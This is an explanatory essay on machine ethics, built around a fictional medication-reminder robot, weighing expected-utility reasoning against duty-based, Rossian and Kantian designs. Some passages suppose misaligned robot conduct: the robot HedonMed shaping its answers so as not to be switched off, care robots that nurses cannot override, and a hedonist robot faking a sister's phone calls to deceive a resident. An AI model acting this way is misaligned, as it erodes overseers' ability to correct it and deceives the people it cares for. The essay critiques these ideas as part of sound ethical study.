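# Human well-being as the standard by which a robot chooses its actions

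## What does it mean for a robot to choose by effects on well-being?

A robot that works among people must repeatedly choose what to do next. One proposal is that it should predict how each option would affect those people and take the one that leaves them best off. Such a robot would try to raise their well-being, or welfare, which is how well a person's life, or a stretch of it, goes for that person. The proposal belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines that act ethically on their own. The philosophical idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, but the engineering is much more recent. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for machines with ethical behaviour as their main focus and found 48, including those that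 existed only as detailed designs.

A fictional robot reminds an elderly woman to take her medicine. She lives alone in a flat with a nurse on call, her mind is clear, and her doctor has prescribed one blood-pressure tablet each morning at eight. The robot can speak with her, detect whether she has opened the pill box, and ring the nurse, but it cannot make her swallow the tablet. One morning at eight, the box is still shut and she is on the phone to her sister. The robot can remind her at once, wait until the call ends, or ring the nurse. The case is plausible, since *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) already cited a robot that helped elderly people with their daily activities in a nursing home.

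### Action selection and Gips's four requirements

Action selection is the part of a robot's control system that picks the next action from those available. On the robotics site Robohub, the roboticist Alan Winfield gives the example of a robot that is heading toward a hole in the ground and can stand still, turn left, carry straight on or move right. A simple program alternates between selecting an action and carrying it out. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an agent of this sort that does all its ethical reasoning during selection, before the robot moves.

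What counts as one action depends on the level of description. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a standard three-layer arrangement in which the top layer generates goals ("deliver package"), the next turns goals into tasks ("pick up object"), and the lowest turns tasks into movements ("move arm up"). Effects on well-being can matter at any of these levels, since an arm that swings too fast can hurt someone. In the medication case, the interesting choice is whether to speak now, rather than how loudly, and that choice is made near the top.

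*Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991) lists four things a robot could use to reason about right and wrong from results: a way to describe the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict the situation each action would lead to, and a way to evaluate how good or desirable a situation is. The robot then takes the action that it predicts will lead to the best situation.

The medication robot's description of its situation might be a short list of facts: it is eight o'clock, the pill box is shut, and the resident is on the telephone. Designers often fix the list of actions in advance, because a robot that examined every possible option at every moment would never act. A language model can now draft such a list. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which takes its situations from science fiction, prompts a model to list both good and bad actions a robot could take at a given moment.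 Predicting the effects of each action is harder than listing the actions. The medication robot has to estimate how likely the resident is to take the tablet if it interrupts her, and how likely she is to take it if the robot waits and she has to remember a promise to do it later.

Gips granted that predicting the effects of an action is extremely difficult, but he located the ethical component of the system in the evaluation. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) shows how simple that component can be. Its planning model contains a table with a number for each fact and each action. To judge a plan by its consequences, one adds up the numbers for the facts that hold when the plan ends and ignores the numbers for the actions, which are there for moral theories on which some acts are good or bad in themselves. If the numbers are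 meant to stand for well-being, this sum leaves out any pain or annoyance that is over before the plan ends, unless the designer has included a fact such as "her call was interrupted".

### Consequentialism, welfarism and act utilitarianism

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Suppose the robot had promised the resident that it would never interrupt her calls. Most people would take the promise itself as a reason to keep quiet. A consequentialist would count only the effects of breaking it, such as her irritation and her distrust of later reminders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* uses promises to make the same point about the classic utilitarians Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick.

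The definition leaves open which results are good. As the same entry notes, a theory that calls an act right if it increases the number of goats in Texas is also consequentialist, though absurd. Welfarism ties consequentialism to people's lives by claiming that only well-being has value in itself. According to Bramble's *Welfarism*, facts about how individuals are faring fully determine which of two possible worlds is better. In the pure form of this view, only levels of well-being count, so nothing can improve unless some being is better off in some way. For the robot, this means that a swallowed tablet or an unbroken record of doses matters only so far as it makes the resident or somebody else better off. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in, and the main candidates are pleasure, the satisfaction of desires and a list of objective goods.

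Bramble treats utilitarianism as consequentialism plus welfarism. Act utilitarians judge each act separately and hold that the right one produces the greatest total well-being. Rule utilitarians look at the effects of types of action, such as killing or stealing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*. Gips wrote the general form of the sum as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures person i's pleasure, happiness or goodness and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. Classic utilitarians give everyone the same weight.

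Engineers who write about consequentialist machines often mean something narrower or looser than this. Tolmeijer and colleagues define consequentialists as people who call an action good if it maximises well-being or utility, which makes the welfarist claim part of the definition. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses the term more loosely. Its formal model describes an agent that acts to bring about states that fit its own values, whatever those are, and that may settle for a state that is good enough (philosophers call this satisficing). The agent need not consider anyone else's well-being. Both usages are legitimate, because classic utilitarianism combines many claims. The Stanford entry separates it into eleven, including that an action is right only if it has the best result, that everyone counts, and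 that everyone counts equally, and notes that most pairs are logically independent. A designer who adopts well-being as a robot's standard has therefore not yet specified whether the robot must maximise it, or whose well-being it should include.

Building a robot that considers consequences does not commit its makers to consequentialism. Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether his robot, which simulates the results of its next possible actions, could be called ethical. She gave a limited yes, which he quotes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). Her reason was that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot could respond to one kind of moral consideration, even if nobody could claim that it chose the right action all things considered.

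### Expected utility, worked on the medication case

A robot has to act before it knows the results. The Stanford entry on consequentialism gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If rightness depends on actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly, though some utilitarians add that she is blameless. If it depends on foreseeable or likely consequences, she acted rightly. A robot always faces the same uncertainty. It may politely remind the resident to take her pills, at a sensible moment, and she may trip on her way to the pill box. Whether or not the reminder was right, the robot could only have chosen it by its likely effects.

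The standard tool for such choices is expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ | a) × U(oₙ)

Here a is the action, o₁ to oₙ are its possible outcomes, and P(o₁ | a) is the probability of outcome o₁ if the robot does a. The rule is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility" (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

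In decision theory, "utility" represents the preferences of the agent who chooses. Cloos's design for Utilibot, a household robot that would maximise human well-being, instead uses "utility" for an action's effect on the person in the house. The mathematics does not change, but the robot's utilities must now accurately reflect the effects on that person as well as be consistent with one another.

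All the numbers that follow are fictional. Suppose that taking the tablet this morning is worth +10 to the resident and missing it −10. Breaking in on her call costs her 3 points, because she has been looking forward to it. A visit from the nurse costs her 8, because she finds it humiliating. If the robot reminds her now, the chance that she takes the tablet is 0.9; if it waits, 0.8, since she may go straight out after the call; if it rings the nurse, 0.95. Then:

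- Remind now: 0.9 × (10 − 3) + 0.1 × (−10 − 3) = 6.3 − 1.3 = 5.0
- Wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 8.0 − 2.0 = 6.0
- Ring the nurse: 0.95 × (10 − 8) + 0.05 × (−10 − 8) = 1.9 − 0.9 = 1.0

The robot waits, although waiting gives the lowest chance that she takes the tablet. With a different drug, every probability might stay the same and only the value of a missed dose might change.

| Action | Missed dose = −10 | Missed dose = −30 | Missed dose = −100 |
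|---|---|---|---|
| Remind now | 5.0 | **3.0** | −4.0 |
| Wait | **6.0** | 2.0 | −12.0 |
| Ring the nurse | 1.0 | 0.0 | **−3.5** |

The best action (in bold) is different in each column. Reminding becomes better than waiting once a missed dose is worse than −20, and ringing the nurse becomes better than reminding once it is worse than −90. The robot's predictions about the resident are the same in every column, so the differences in its behaviour come entirely from Gips's fourth requirement. An error in the utilities would be hard to spot from outside, because the robot would still do its sums correctly.

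### A criterion of rightness and a decision procedure

The example covers only one person over one morning, but act utilitarianism counts effects on everyone, for all time. The reminder also affects the sister, the nurse and the nurse's other patients, and its effects continue for years. Critics object that no agent can calculate all such effects for every option, and some have raised this objection specifically against building utilitarian machines.

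The usual reply to objections from practical difficulty is to distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which an agent follows to decide what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that these objections fail because they confuse the two. Bentham did not expect anyone to work through his calculus before "every moral judgment". The Stanford entry compares this to investing, where the criterion of a good stock is its total return, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund and stop calculating. Similarly, an act can be right because it produces the most well-being, even if the agent chose it by habit or by a simple rule. Utilitarians often add that people who try to calculate will make so many mistakes that they produce less well-being than people who don't.

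Cloos adopts this reply for his robot. He considers the objections that utilitarianism requires omniscience, since only actual results count, and that the computation would never finish. He answers both by keeping act utilitarianism as the criterion of right action while having the robot choose by maximising expected utility over a limited set of outcomes it can model.

The answer works against the charge of impossibility, but it gives less support to the procedure Cloos picks. Once the criterion is separated from the procedure, procedures have to be judged by the criterion, and the best one might not use utilities at all. A robot with the rule "remind at eight, but never during a telephone call, and ring the nurse after two missed days" might serve the resident better than one that multiplies doubtful probabilities by doubtful values. Finding out which does better would require comparing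 how residents fare with each.

Some philosophers also doubt that the criterion and the decision procedure can be kept separate. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but holds that it can be problematic to do this while excluding rules from the criterion. Others complain that a criterion loses its force if agents ignore it when they decide. The Stanford entry replies that the criterion still helps in choosing and improving procedures. That reply is stronger for robots than for people, because someone actually chooses a robot's procedure before it acts.

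### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Writing out the procedure is only one way to get it into the robot. Tolmeijer and colleagues credit a 2005 paper by Allen and others with dividing machine ethics into top-down approaches, which start from a theory, bottom-up approaches, which learn, and hybrids of the two. In a top-down medication robot, the designers would write in the expected-utility formula and the table of utilities. They could instead write in a list of duties, so top-down design does not imply consequentialism. A bottom-up robot would start from examples, perhaps several thousand mornings on which experienced nurses had judged whether a reminder was well timed, and would learn to behave as the nurses approve. It might contain no number for well-being. A hybrid could keep the written formula and learn the probabilities from the resident's habits. Cloos's design is a hybrid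 that fixes the utilities in advance and adjusts the probabilities of injury and emergency as the robot observes its user.

The labels have older meanings in robotics that can mislead. Cloos uses "bottom-up" to describe robots like those of Rodney Brooks, who built machines from many simple reactive controllers without extensive high-level deliberation. Brooks doubted that robots could perceive anything as abstract as "injury" or "harm". Cloos concluded hopefully that a robot might start to act ethically without grasping ethical principles, just as Brooks's robots behaved as if they were intelligent without central reasoning.

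A learned robot can still have well-being as its design target, even if it doesn't calculate well-being when it chooses an action. "Design target" can mean the quantity that the robot computes at each step, as in the worked example, or the standard its makers use to compare versions of the whole machine and decide which to install. An alarm clock that rings at eight computes nothing about anyone's well-being, but makers with well-being as their target in the second sense would install it instead of the calculating robot if residents lived better with it.

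## Why make well-being the standard, and not duties or rules?

The makers of the medication robot could build it to keep its promises, or to obey a rule against interrupting telephone calls, even when breaking the promise or rule would be better for the resident. This approach follows deontology, the view that an act can be a duty, or wrong, for reasons other than its results. Anyone who wants well-being to be the only standard has to show that such duties are not binding in themselves, or at least that robots can do without them.

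### Well-being as the only ultimate reason

Smakman (2016), in *Robots and moral obligations*, argues that robots can do without them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only well-being gives ultimate reasons to act, meaning reasons that do not derive from further reasons.
2. Moral obligation and moral wrongness therefore give no ultimate reasons. People keep these concepts because they help to assess agents, to take a stand, and to motivate and reinforce behaviour.
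3. Robots are completely rational agents, so they need no extra motivation.
4. Therefore there is no ultimate reason to program robots with these concepts. A concept of what promotes well-being is enough.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), he imagines a man who could kill his rich uncle Jack and use the inheritance to relieve his own misery. The man has reasons not to kill Jack, since Jack and his friends and relations would lose well-being. Crisp denies that the wrongness of the killing is a further reason. He explains why it feels like one by comparing morality with law. Guilt and blame enforce morality as police and courts enforce the law, and guilt and blame work better if people believe that wrongness itself counts against an act. Crisp also imagines rational beings so benevolent that they need no such enforcement, and Smakman's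 robot seems to be one of them. Crisp suggests that such beings would be missing nothing if the idea of wrongness had never occurred to them.

Crisp's conclusion is about philosophical theory, however, and he is content for people to keep condemning acts as wrong in everyday life. A robot's program is closer to everyday life than to theory. Even if well-being is the criterion of rightness, "keep your promises" may belong in the robot's decision procedure, because residents could then rely on its promises. Smakman's third premise also covers only one use of moral concepts. The medication robot needs no guilt because it isn't tempted to neglect the resident, but it can easily misjudge how much an interruption will harm her. If a robot predicts badly, it may need fixed rules as much as a selfish person does, even if its motives are perfect.

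Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, disputes the first premise. He thinks the killing of Jack is a poor test and proposes a case in which the harm is equal on both sides. Someone can stop one driver from accidentally running over an unconscious person with a digger, or stop another driver from doing so maliciously. On Crisp's view, the reasons are equally strong. Fletcher finds it plausible that there is more reason to stop the malicious driver, because his act is wrong. A defender of Crisp could answer that malicious people tend to strike again, but this changes the case, which concerns a single event.

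Fletcher adapts another case from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Two possible worlds contain equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people. In World 1 the virtuous have 110 units of well-being and the vicious have 100, and in World 2 the figures are reversed. If all reasons come from well-being, there is no more reason to bring about World 1 than World 2, yet World 1 seems preferable. Fletcher complains that Crisp chose easier opponents, such as G. E. Moore, who thought that a beautiful world would be better than a filthy one even if nobody ever saw either. Fletcher does not claim that Ross's case refutes Crisp.

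These cases matter less for a care robot than for a general theory of ethics. Few people would want the robot to give better reminders to residents of better character, so it might be a merit that it ignores what people deserve. It is more troubling that it ignores malice. Suppose two residents are missing their tablets, one because she lost them and the other because a neighbour hid them out of spite, and the robot can alert the nurse to only one of them. If the harm is the same, a robot that considers only harm has no reason to choose one resident over the other.

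### A single duty to satisfice expected welfare

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, reach a similar conclusion from a claim about human duties:

1. People have a single overriding duty, which is to satisfice expected welfare, or in other words to secure enough of it.
2. Whatever duties people have, machines that act have too.
3. So this is also the single overriding duty of such machines.

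Lucas and Comstock assume that happiness is the only good, and they count a decision as good enough if it increases happiness for some people without causing anyone unhappiness. This condition is very hard to meet when medicine is scarce. Their own example seems to break it, because a doctor leaves Paul in mild pain so that Peter, who will die without the same drug, can have it. They also end the chapter by giving machines "only the duty to produce the greatest good", which requires maximising. The argument is easier to follow as a defence of ordinary act utilitarianism that allows for the time and effort of gathering information and calculating.

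One objection is that moral values have no price. If John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it, he has misunderstood friendship, and a larger sum would not help. Lucas and Comstock reply that everyone who tries to build ethics into a machine has to put numbers on values. They add that this may be no harder than rating pain from 1 to 10 for a doctor. Patients find the question odd, but with some urging they usually settle on a number or a range.

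The comparison with pain supports less than they need. A patient who rates her pain as "six" has ranked it against other sensations of her own. The robot would need to compare different kinds of harm, such as how much pain is as bad as a betrayal by a friend, and her rating doesn't tell it that. Not every machine ethics needs numbers for values, either. A robot with the rule "never lie to the resident" only has to recognise lies. Numbers become necessary when the designers allow one value to outweigh another.

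Another objection is that the first premise assumes consequentialism. Lucas and Comstock respond mainly by raising doubts about the alternatives: divine command theory needs a supernatural lawgiver, natural law needs a fixed human nature, and virtue theorists deny that numbers can represent moral goods. The last complaint comes close to rejecting a theory because it is hard to program, but they insist that they chose utilitarianism because it is the most defensible theory, and that its suitability for machines is a bonus.

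They consider one objection to the second premise, that machines might have an extra duty always to defer to human judgement, but reject it because human judgement is prone to prejudice and bias. That reason is not enough, because the robot's initial values come from human experts, as they admit, so it may inherit the same biases. Deference also protects against faults in the robot. If a designer has typed −100 instead of −10, the resident's "leave me alone" may be the only sign that something is wrong.

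HedonMed, the imagined robot that follows their theory, makes the problem more serious. At first it would give much the same answers as a robot built on conventional duties, but its answers might become counterintuitive as it gathered more information. If it predicted that people would find an answer so inhumane that they would switch it off, it would have a decisive reason not to give that answer. Lucas and Comstock offer this as reassurance that HedonMed will stay in step with its culture. But if HedonMed chose its answers partly to avoid being switched off, acceptable answers would no longer be good evidence of acceptable reasoning.

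### Robots without projects, and the people they affect

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that utilitarianism demands too much of the person acting. In one of his examples, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. Utilitarians might be able to justify saving his wife, but Williams thought that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". On this view, impartial morality alienates people from the attachments and projects that make their lives their own. Williams was objecting to the justification itself, so his objection still applies if utilitarianism is only a criterion of rightness and the man need not deliberate like a utilitarian.

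Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, finds this objection powerful against human utilitarians but doubts that it applies to robots. Whether a robot has projects of its own is largely up to its designers, and a robot without any gives up nothing by being impartial. He adds that it may be immoral to give a robot a self with such projects and then require the robot to suppress that self. Crisp's theory leads to the same difference between humans and robots. According to Heathwood's review of *Reasons and the Good*, Crisp holds that people's own well-being gives them reasons to act, as does the well-being of others. A robot with no well-being of its own would have only that of others to consider.

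Grau takes his examples from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. A robot rescues the detective Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, instead of a girl with an 11% chance, and Spooner never forgives the robot. Perhaps the robot miscalculated, since the girl had more years to live and more people who would grieve for her. By the film's figures, trying to save her would have had the higher expected utility only if her survival was worth more than about 4.1 times as much as his (0.45 ÷ 0.11). Grau thinks Spooner really objects to the robot calculating at all. This objection is again about the rescuer's character, and it is weaker when the rescuer is a machine.

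Whether a robot has projects of its own makes no difference to the people it acts on. Grau describes a utilitarian doctor who kills one healthy but lonely person and uses his organs to save five others. John Rawls identified the fault in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A woman can sensibly accept pain today for her own benefit tomorrow, but utilitarians extend this reasoning to whole societies, where one person may suffer for another's benefit. Grau concludes that there are strong grounds for rejecting robots that treat humans in a utilitarian way, though he thinks utilitarianism might suit the way sentient robots without individual identities treat one another.

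The objection hardly applies to the medication robot while the robot considers only the resident, because her irritation and her health belong to the same life. It matters once the robot trades her interests against those of the nurse's other patients. Even then, it is an objection to adding up well-being across people, not to making well-being the standard. Heathwood reports that Crisp, who grounds every reason in well-being, gives priority to the worse off. But priority is weaker than a right, because even if the lonely man's well-being counted double, he would still lose his organs if five equally valuable lives depended on them.

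### Ross's plural duties

Ross wrote in 1930 that people have about half a dozen basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude, distributing goods fairly, helping others and not harming them. These duties are prima facie, meaning each binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross thought that a mature person who considers them carefully can see that we have these duties, just as one can see that an axiom of geometry is true. If the medication robot has promised not to interrupt calls, Ross would count the promise itself as a reason to stay silent. He would also count the benefit of the tablet as a reason to speak, and this outweighs the promise if the drug is important enough.

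Act utilitarianism naturally appeals to programmers. *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (2011) uses it to support the claim that ethics can be computed, since Bentham himself called it "moral arithmetic". Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher who did early work in machine ethics, nevertheless chose Ross's theory for their medication-reminding robot. According to Lucas and Comstock, the Andersons think it reflects the complexity of moral deliberation better than Kant's absolute duties or utilitarian maximising, combines the strengths of theories based on results and theories based on duty, and adapts better to the dilemmas of different domains. They particularly value its room for "needed exceptions".

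Lucas and Comstock agree that a robot should start out by acting consistently with Ross's duties, which work well when time and information are short. But they accuse the Andersons of begging the question about exceptions, because a moral theory should settle whether the exceptions people make are justified. The same charge can be made against Lucas and Comstock. If strong moral convictions cannot count against a theory, it is unclear what could show that utilitarianism is wrong, and they themselves say that moral theorising has to begin from considered judgements.

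They also exaggerate the difference between the two designs. According to their summary, the Andersons' robot stops calculating when it reaches a conclusion that contradicts a duty, whereas HedonMed carries on. But prima facie duties can be overridden, and earlier in the chapter they describe that robot overriding its duty to respect the patient's autonomy when enough is at stake. Both robots weigh considerations, and the difference is whether a promise counts in itself or only through its effects on happiness.

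Ross's extra duties create a problem because he gave no procedure for deciding which one prevails. A programmer has to find the weights elsewhere, and the Andersons drew on the judgements of medical ethicists. A utilitarian robot needs weights too, since somebody has to compare humiliation with high blood pressure, but in principle there is a fact about how much each affects the resident's life. It is harder to say what fact would determine how many points to deduct for a broken promise.

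### A Kantian test for social robots

Absolute rules avoid the weighing, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the most famous attempt at them. His first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, point out that such laws do not settle how a robot should distribute harm when somebody will be hurt whatever it does. They propose replacing the laws with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which an act is moral if one could want its maxim, the personal principle behind it, to become a law for everyone.

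They argue against using benefit as the standard. If a fully rational robot always served its user's long-term interest, they say, it would never need a law to restrain it, so long-term benefit cannot be what justifies such laws. Smakman also starts from a fully rational robot but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that it can do without the concept of obligation. His inference seems better, because the fact that such a robot wouldn't need a law does not show that benefits are morally irrelevant.

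Fink and colleagues have a better argument, based on David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Someone with free will designed the algorithm and has to answer for it, even though engineers may say that the data or the optimisation model left them no choice. In the medication case, a record of ten thousand mornings could show how often residents take their tablets after an interruption, but not that a missed dose should count for −10.

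The proposed algorithm uses simulation to test whether one would want each possible action to become a universal law. The robot may perform the action only if the result agrees with a consensus reached in public discussion. People may consider benefits to the community in that discussion, so utility can influence the laws even though the robot may not calculate the utility of a particular act.

It is hard to see how the simulation would settle the medication case. "Interrupt calls to give medical reminders" sounds like a poor universal law and "interrupt calls when a missed dose would be dangerous" sounds like a good one, but the robot's act on a given morning might fit both. Somebody has to decide which features belong in the maxim. To judge whether everyone would want care robots to follow it, we would also want to know what happens to residents when they do. The more useful part of the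 proposal is its demand that the people affected should agree to the robot's rules, which does not require Kant's test.

### Programming an act and performing it

Lucas and Comstock start from the premise that machines have the same duties as people. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reject a similar claim, which they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis: it is permissible to program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. They argue that programming is more like acquiring a disposition than like acting, and that it can be right to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person to do.

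Some of their cases depend on deterrence. Suppose a police force publicly programs its robots to attack any hostage-taker with lethal force, even if this would also kill the hostages. If potential kidnappers know this, there will probably be no kidnappings. It would be wrong for a human operator facing actual hostages to give the same order.

Their main case does not depend on deterrence. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB respectively and suffer from the same disease. It will soon progress to stage A, B or AB, each equally likely, and all three patients will reach the same stage. Untreated, the disease will spare the patient whose blood type matches the stage and kill the other two. A drug would save those two but kill the matching patient, and the machine must give it to all three or to none.

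| Stage | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca, Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali, Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali, Bianca | Annabelle |

Once the stage of the disease is known, a doctor who gives the drug knowingly kills a particular patient who would have lived, to save two others. Most people would balk at that. Before the disease has progressed, programming a machine to give the drug later reduces each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Francis and Karhu think it is permissible to write that program, even though the machine will do what the doctor should refuse to do.

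A critic can reply that the programmer knows the act will be wrong at whichever stage the disease reaches, and so should regard it as wrong now. Francis and Karhu answer by dividing the drug into three, each affecting one patient. Giving Ali his own drug halves his risk of death and affects nobody else, so it is permissible. The same goes for Bianca and Annabelle, and giving all three drugs at once amounts to giving the original drug. They also note that delivering millions of doses of aspirin for minor headaches is bound to cause a few fatal traffic accidents, yet hardly anyone would stop the deliveries, even people who think no number of headaches could justify a death.

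The philosopher Johann Frick holds that every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time it happens, even if a machine carries it out. His example is an automatic process that picks ten of a hundred paraplegic children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Francis and Karhu reply that machines are not moral agents, so only the human decision to start the process needs justification, not what the machine does later. They think the experiment may still be wrong, but not because of when the killing happens. Pressing a button that immediately kills ten random children, whose bodies doctors then study, seems just as bad, even though every later stage of that procedure would be justifiable.

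The argument partly supports making well-being the standard. When designers don't know who will gain and who will lose, the program with the best expected total may also be the best bet for every individual, and then nobody has an obvious complaint based on the separateness of persons. This requires the risks to be shared fairly. A rule that regularly sacrificed residents without families would fail, because those residents could see in advance that they would lose. Even equal chances may not be enough. Francis and Karhu cite the suggestion that everyone could improve their prospects by letting a machine kill randomly chosen healthy people for their organs, which most people would find abhorrent. They claim only that an act has some justification if it is in everyone's prospective interest.

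Human oversight creates a further problem, because if the doctor can still stop the machine once the stage is known, it seems right to program it and then right to stop it. Francis and Karhu suggest restricting their claim to cases where nobody can intervene, or treating the earlier decision like a fair lottery whose result people should accept. Under the restriction, the claim would apply to a care robot only if nurses could not override it, which would also prevent them from correcting its mistakes.

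Designers also cannot dismiss a hard case for being rare. Francis and Karhu consider cars that each have a 0.01% chance of being in a certain kind of collision. If a company sells 100,000 of them, the chance that all of them avoid it is about 0.0045%.

### What people want from such machines

Research on self-driving cars also provides evidence about whether people want machines that reason by consequences. Fink and colleagues cite experiments by Bonnefon and others, published in 2016, on cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred to travel in cars that put passengers' safety first. Fink and colleagues also cite 2018 research by Awad and others indicating that moral preferences differ between countries and demographic groups.

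Neither result shows what a robot ought to do, since people can approve of bad rules and refuse good ones. But both results are a problem for a standard based on public agreement, because people may not accept in their own homes the rule they endorse for everyone. A buyer might similarly approve of robots that divide a nurse's time efficiently among her patients, yet want her own mother's robot to call the nurse whenever her mother needs one.

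Lucas and Comstock face the same conflict. They begin by saying that patients will trust a care machine only if it always puts the individual patient's welfare first, but later describe a theory that gives everyone's welfare equal weight. A robot with one patient can do both only while nobody else has a stronger claim to the nurse or the medicine.

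## Which account of well-being should the robot use?

Even a robot with only one resident to consider needs an account of what makes her life go well. In the worked example, a missed tablet counted as a loss of 10 points for the resident and an interruption as a loss of 3. Those points could measure how she feels, how far she gets what she wants, or how much she has of things like friendship and knowledge, which may be good for her regardless of what she feels or wants.

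In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), Parfit roughly divided theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories, a division that is now standard. Psychologists often add a eudaimonic account, which concerns how fully a person functions, though philosophers usually class it as a kind of objective list.

Roger Crisp points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that each account has to explain which things make a life go well and what makes those things good. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both think that the resident's telephone calls with her sister are good for her, the hedonist because the calls are pleasant and the desire theorist because she wants them. The robot can ignore this disagreement until she wants a call that will upset her, when the two may disagree about whether the call is good for her.

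### Hedonism and experienced utility

According to hedonism, well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. In Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. The account is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit the resident if she never enjoyed it or its results.

Twentieth-century economists largely gave up on measuring pleasure and inferred people's utility from their choices instead. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the utility inferred from choices decision utility and contrast it with experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent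 between the toasters. A robot that learned his preferences from his choices would put out either toaster, whereas a robot that noticed him gasp and pull back his hand would throw the faulty one away.

Experienced utility starts from the pleasure or distress of each moment, or instant utility. Kahneman and colleagues derive a rule for adding up moments from three axioms:

- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not change the total.
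- Making a moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch of experience with a better one improves the whole.

If these axioms hold, the total utility U of an episode is the area under a curve:

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a nondecreasing function that assigns 0 to a neutral moment. Ratings of pleasure might only rank moments, so v converts them into amounts that can be added. The last axiom is plausible only if u(t) already includes the effects of earlier moments, such as a morning of tennis making a long walk less pleasant.

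The formula has no discount for delay. An hour of pain in ten years counts as much as an equally painful hour today, so a hedonist medication robot could give a future stroke less weight for being unlikely, but not for being far off.

People's memories do not follow the formula. In one experiment, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it added half a minute of discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its end. Among the participants who felt a clear improvement, mean pain on a 14-point scale was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the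 peak, the extra half minute lowered the peak-end average from 8.5 to about 6.5.

A robot that helps someone with painful stretching exercises would have to choose between these measures. It should stop when the exercises are finished if it goes by the sum of her experience, but add a medically useless minute of milder discomfort if it goes by her later ratings. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in half of them, and those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to come back for later examinations. If that happened, a hedonist could approve of the extra minute too, because those examinations might prevent more suffering than the extra minute caused.

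The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life. He then imagined a machine that transforms you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and another that produces any result in the world you would have wanted to bring about. According to a *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* from Florida International University, he concluded that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

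Crisp thinks the strongest hedonist reply is to explain the intuition away. People who constantly pursue pleasure get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game. They will enjoy their lives more if they believe that reading and friendship are valuable in themselves, so by hedonism's own standard such beliefs would be useful even if they were false. This weakens the intuition as evidence against hedonism but does not show that the beliefs are false.

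A care robot could plausibly face a version of this thought experiment. Suppose a resident's sister has stopped phoning, and the robot can imitate the sister's voice well enough that the resident will never find out. A hedonist robot would track how the resident feels from moment to moment, using her answers, her face or some other proxy. By that standard, fake calls would be as good as real ones, and better if the sister was bad-tempered.

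### Actual, informed and adapted desires

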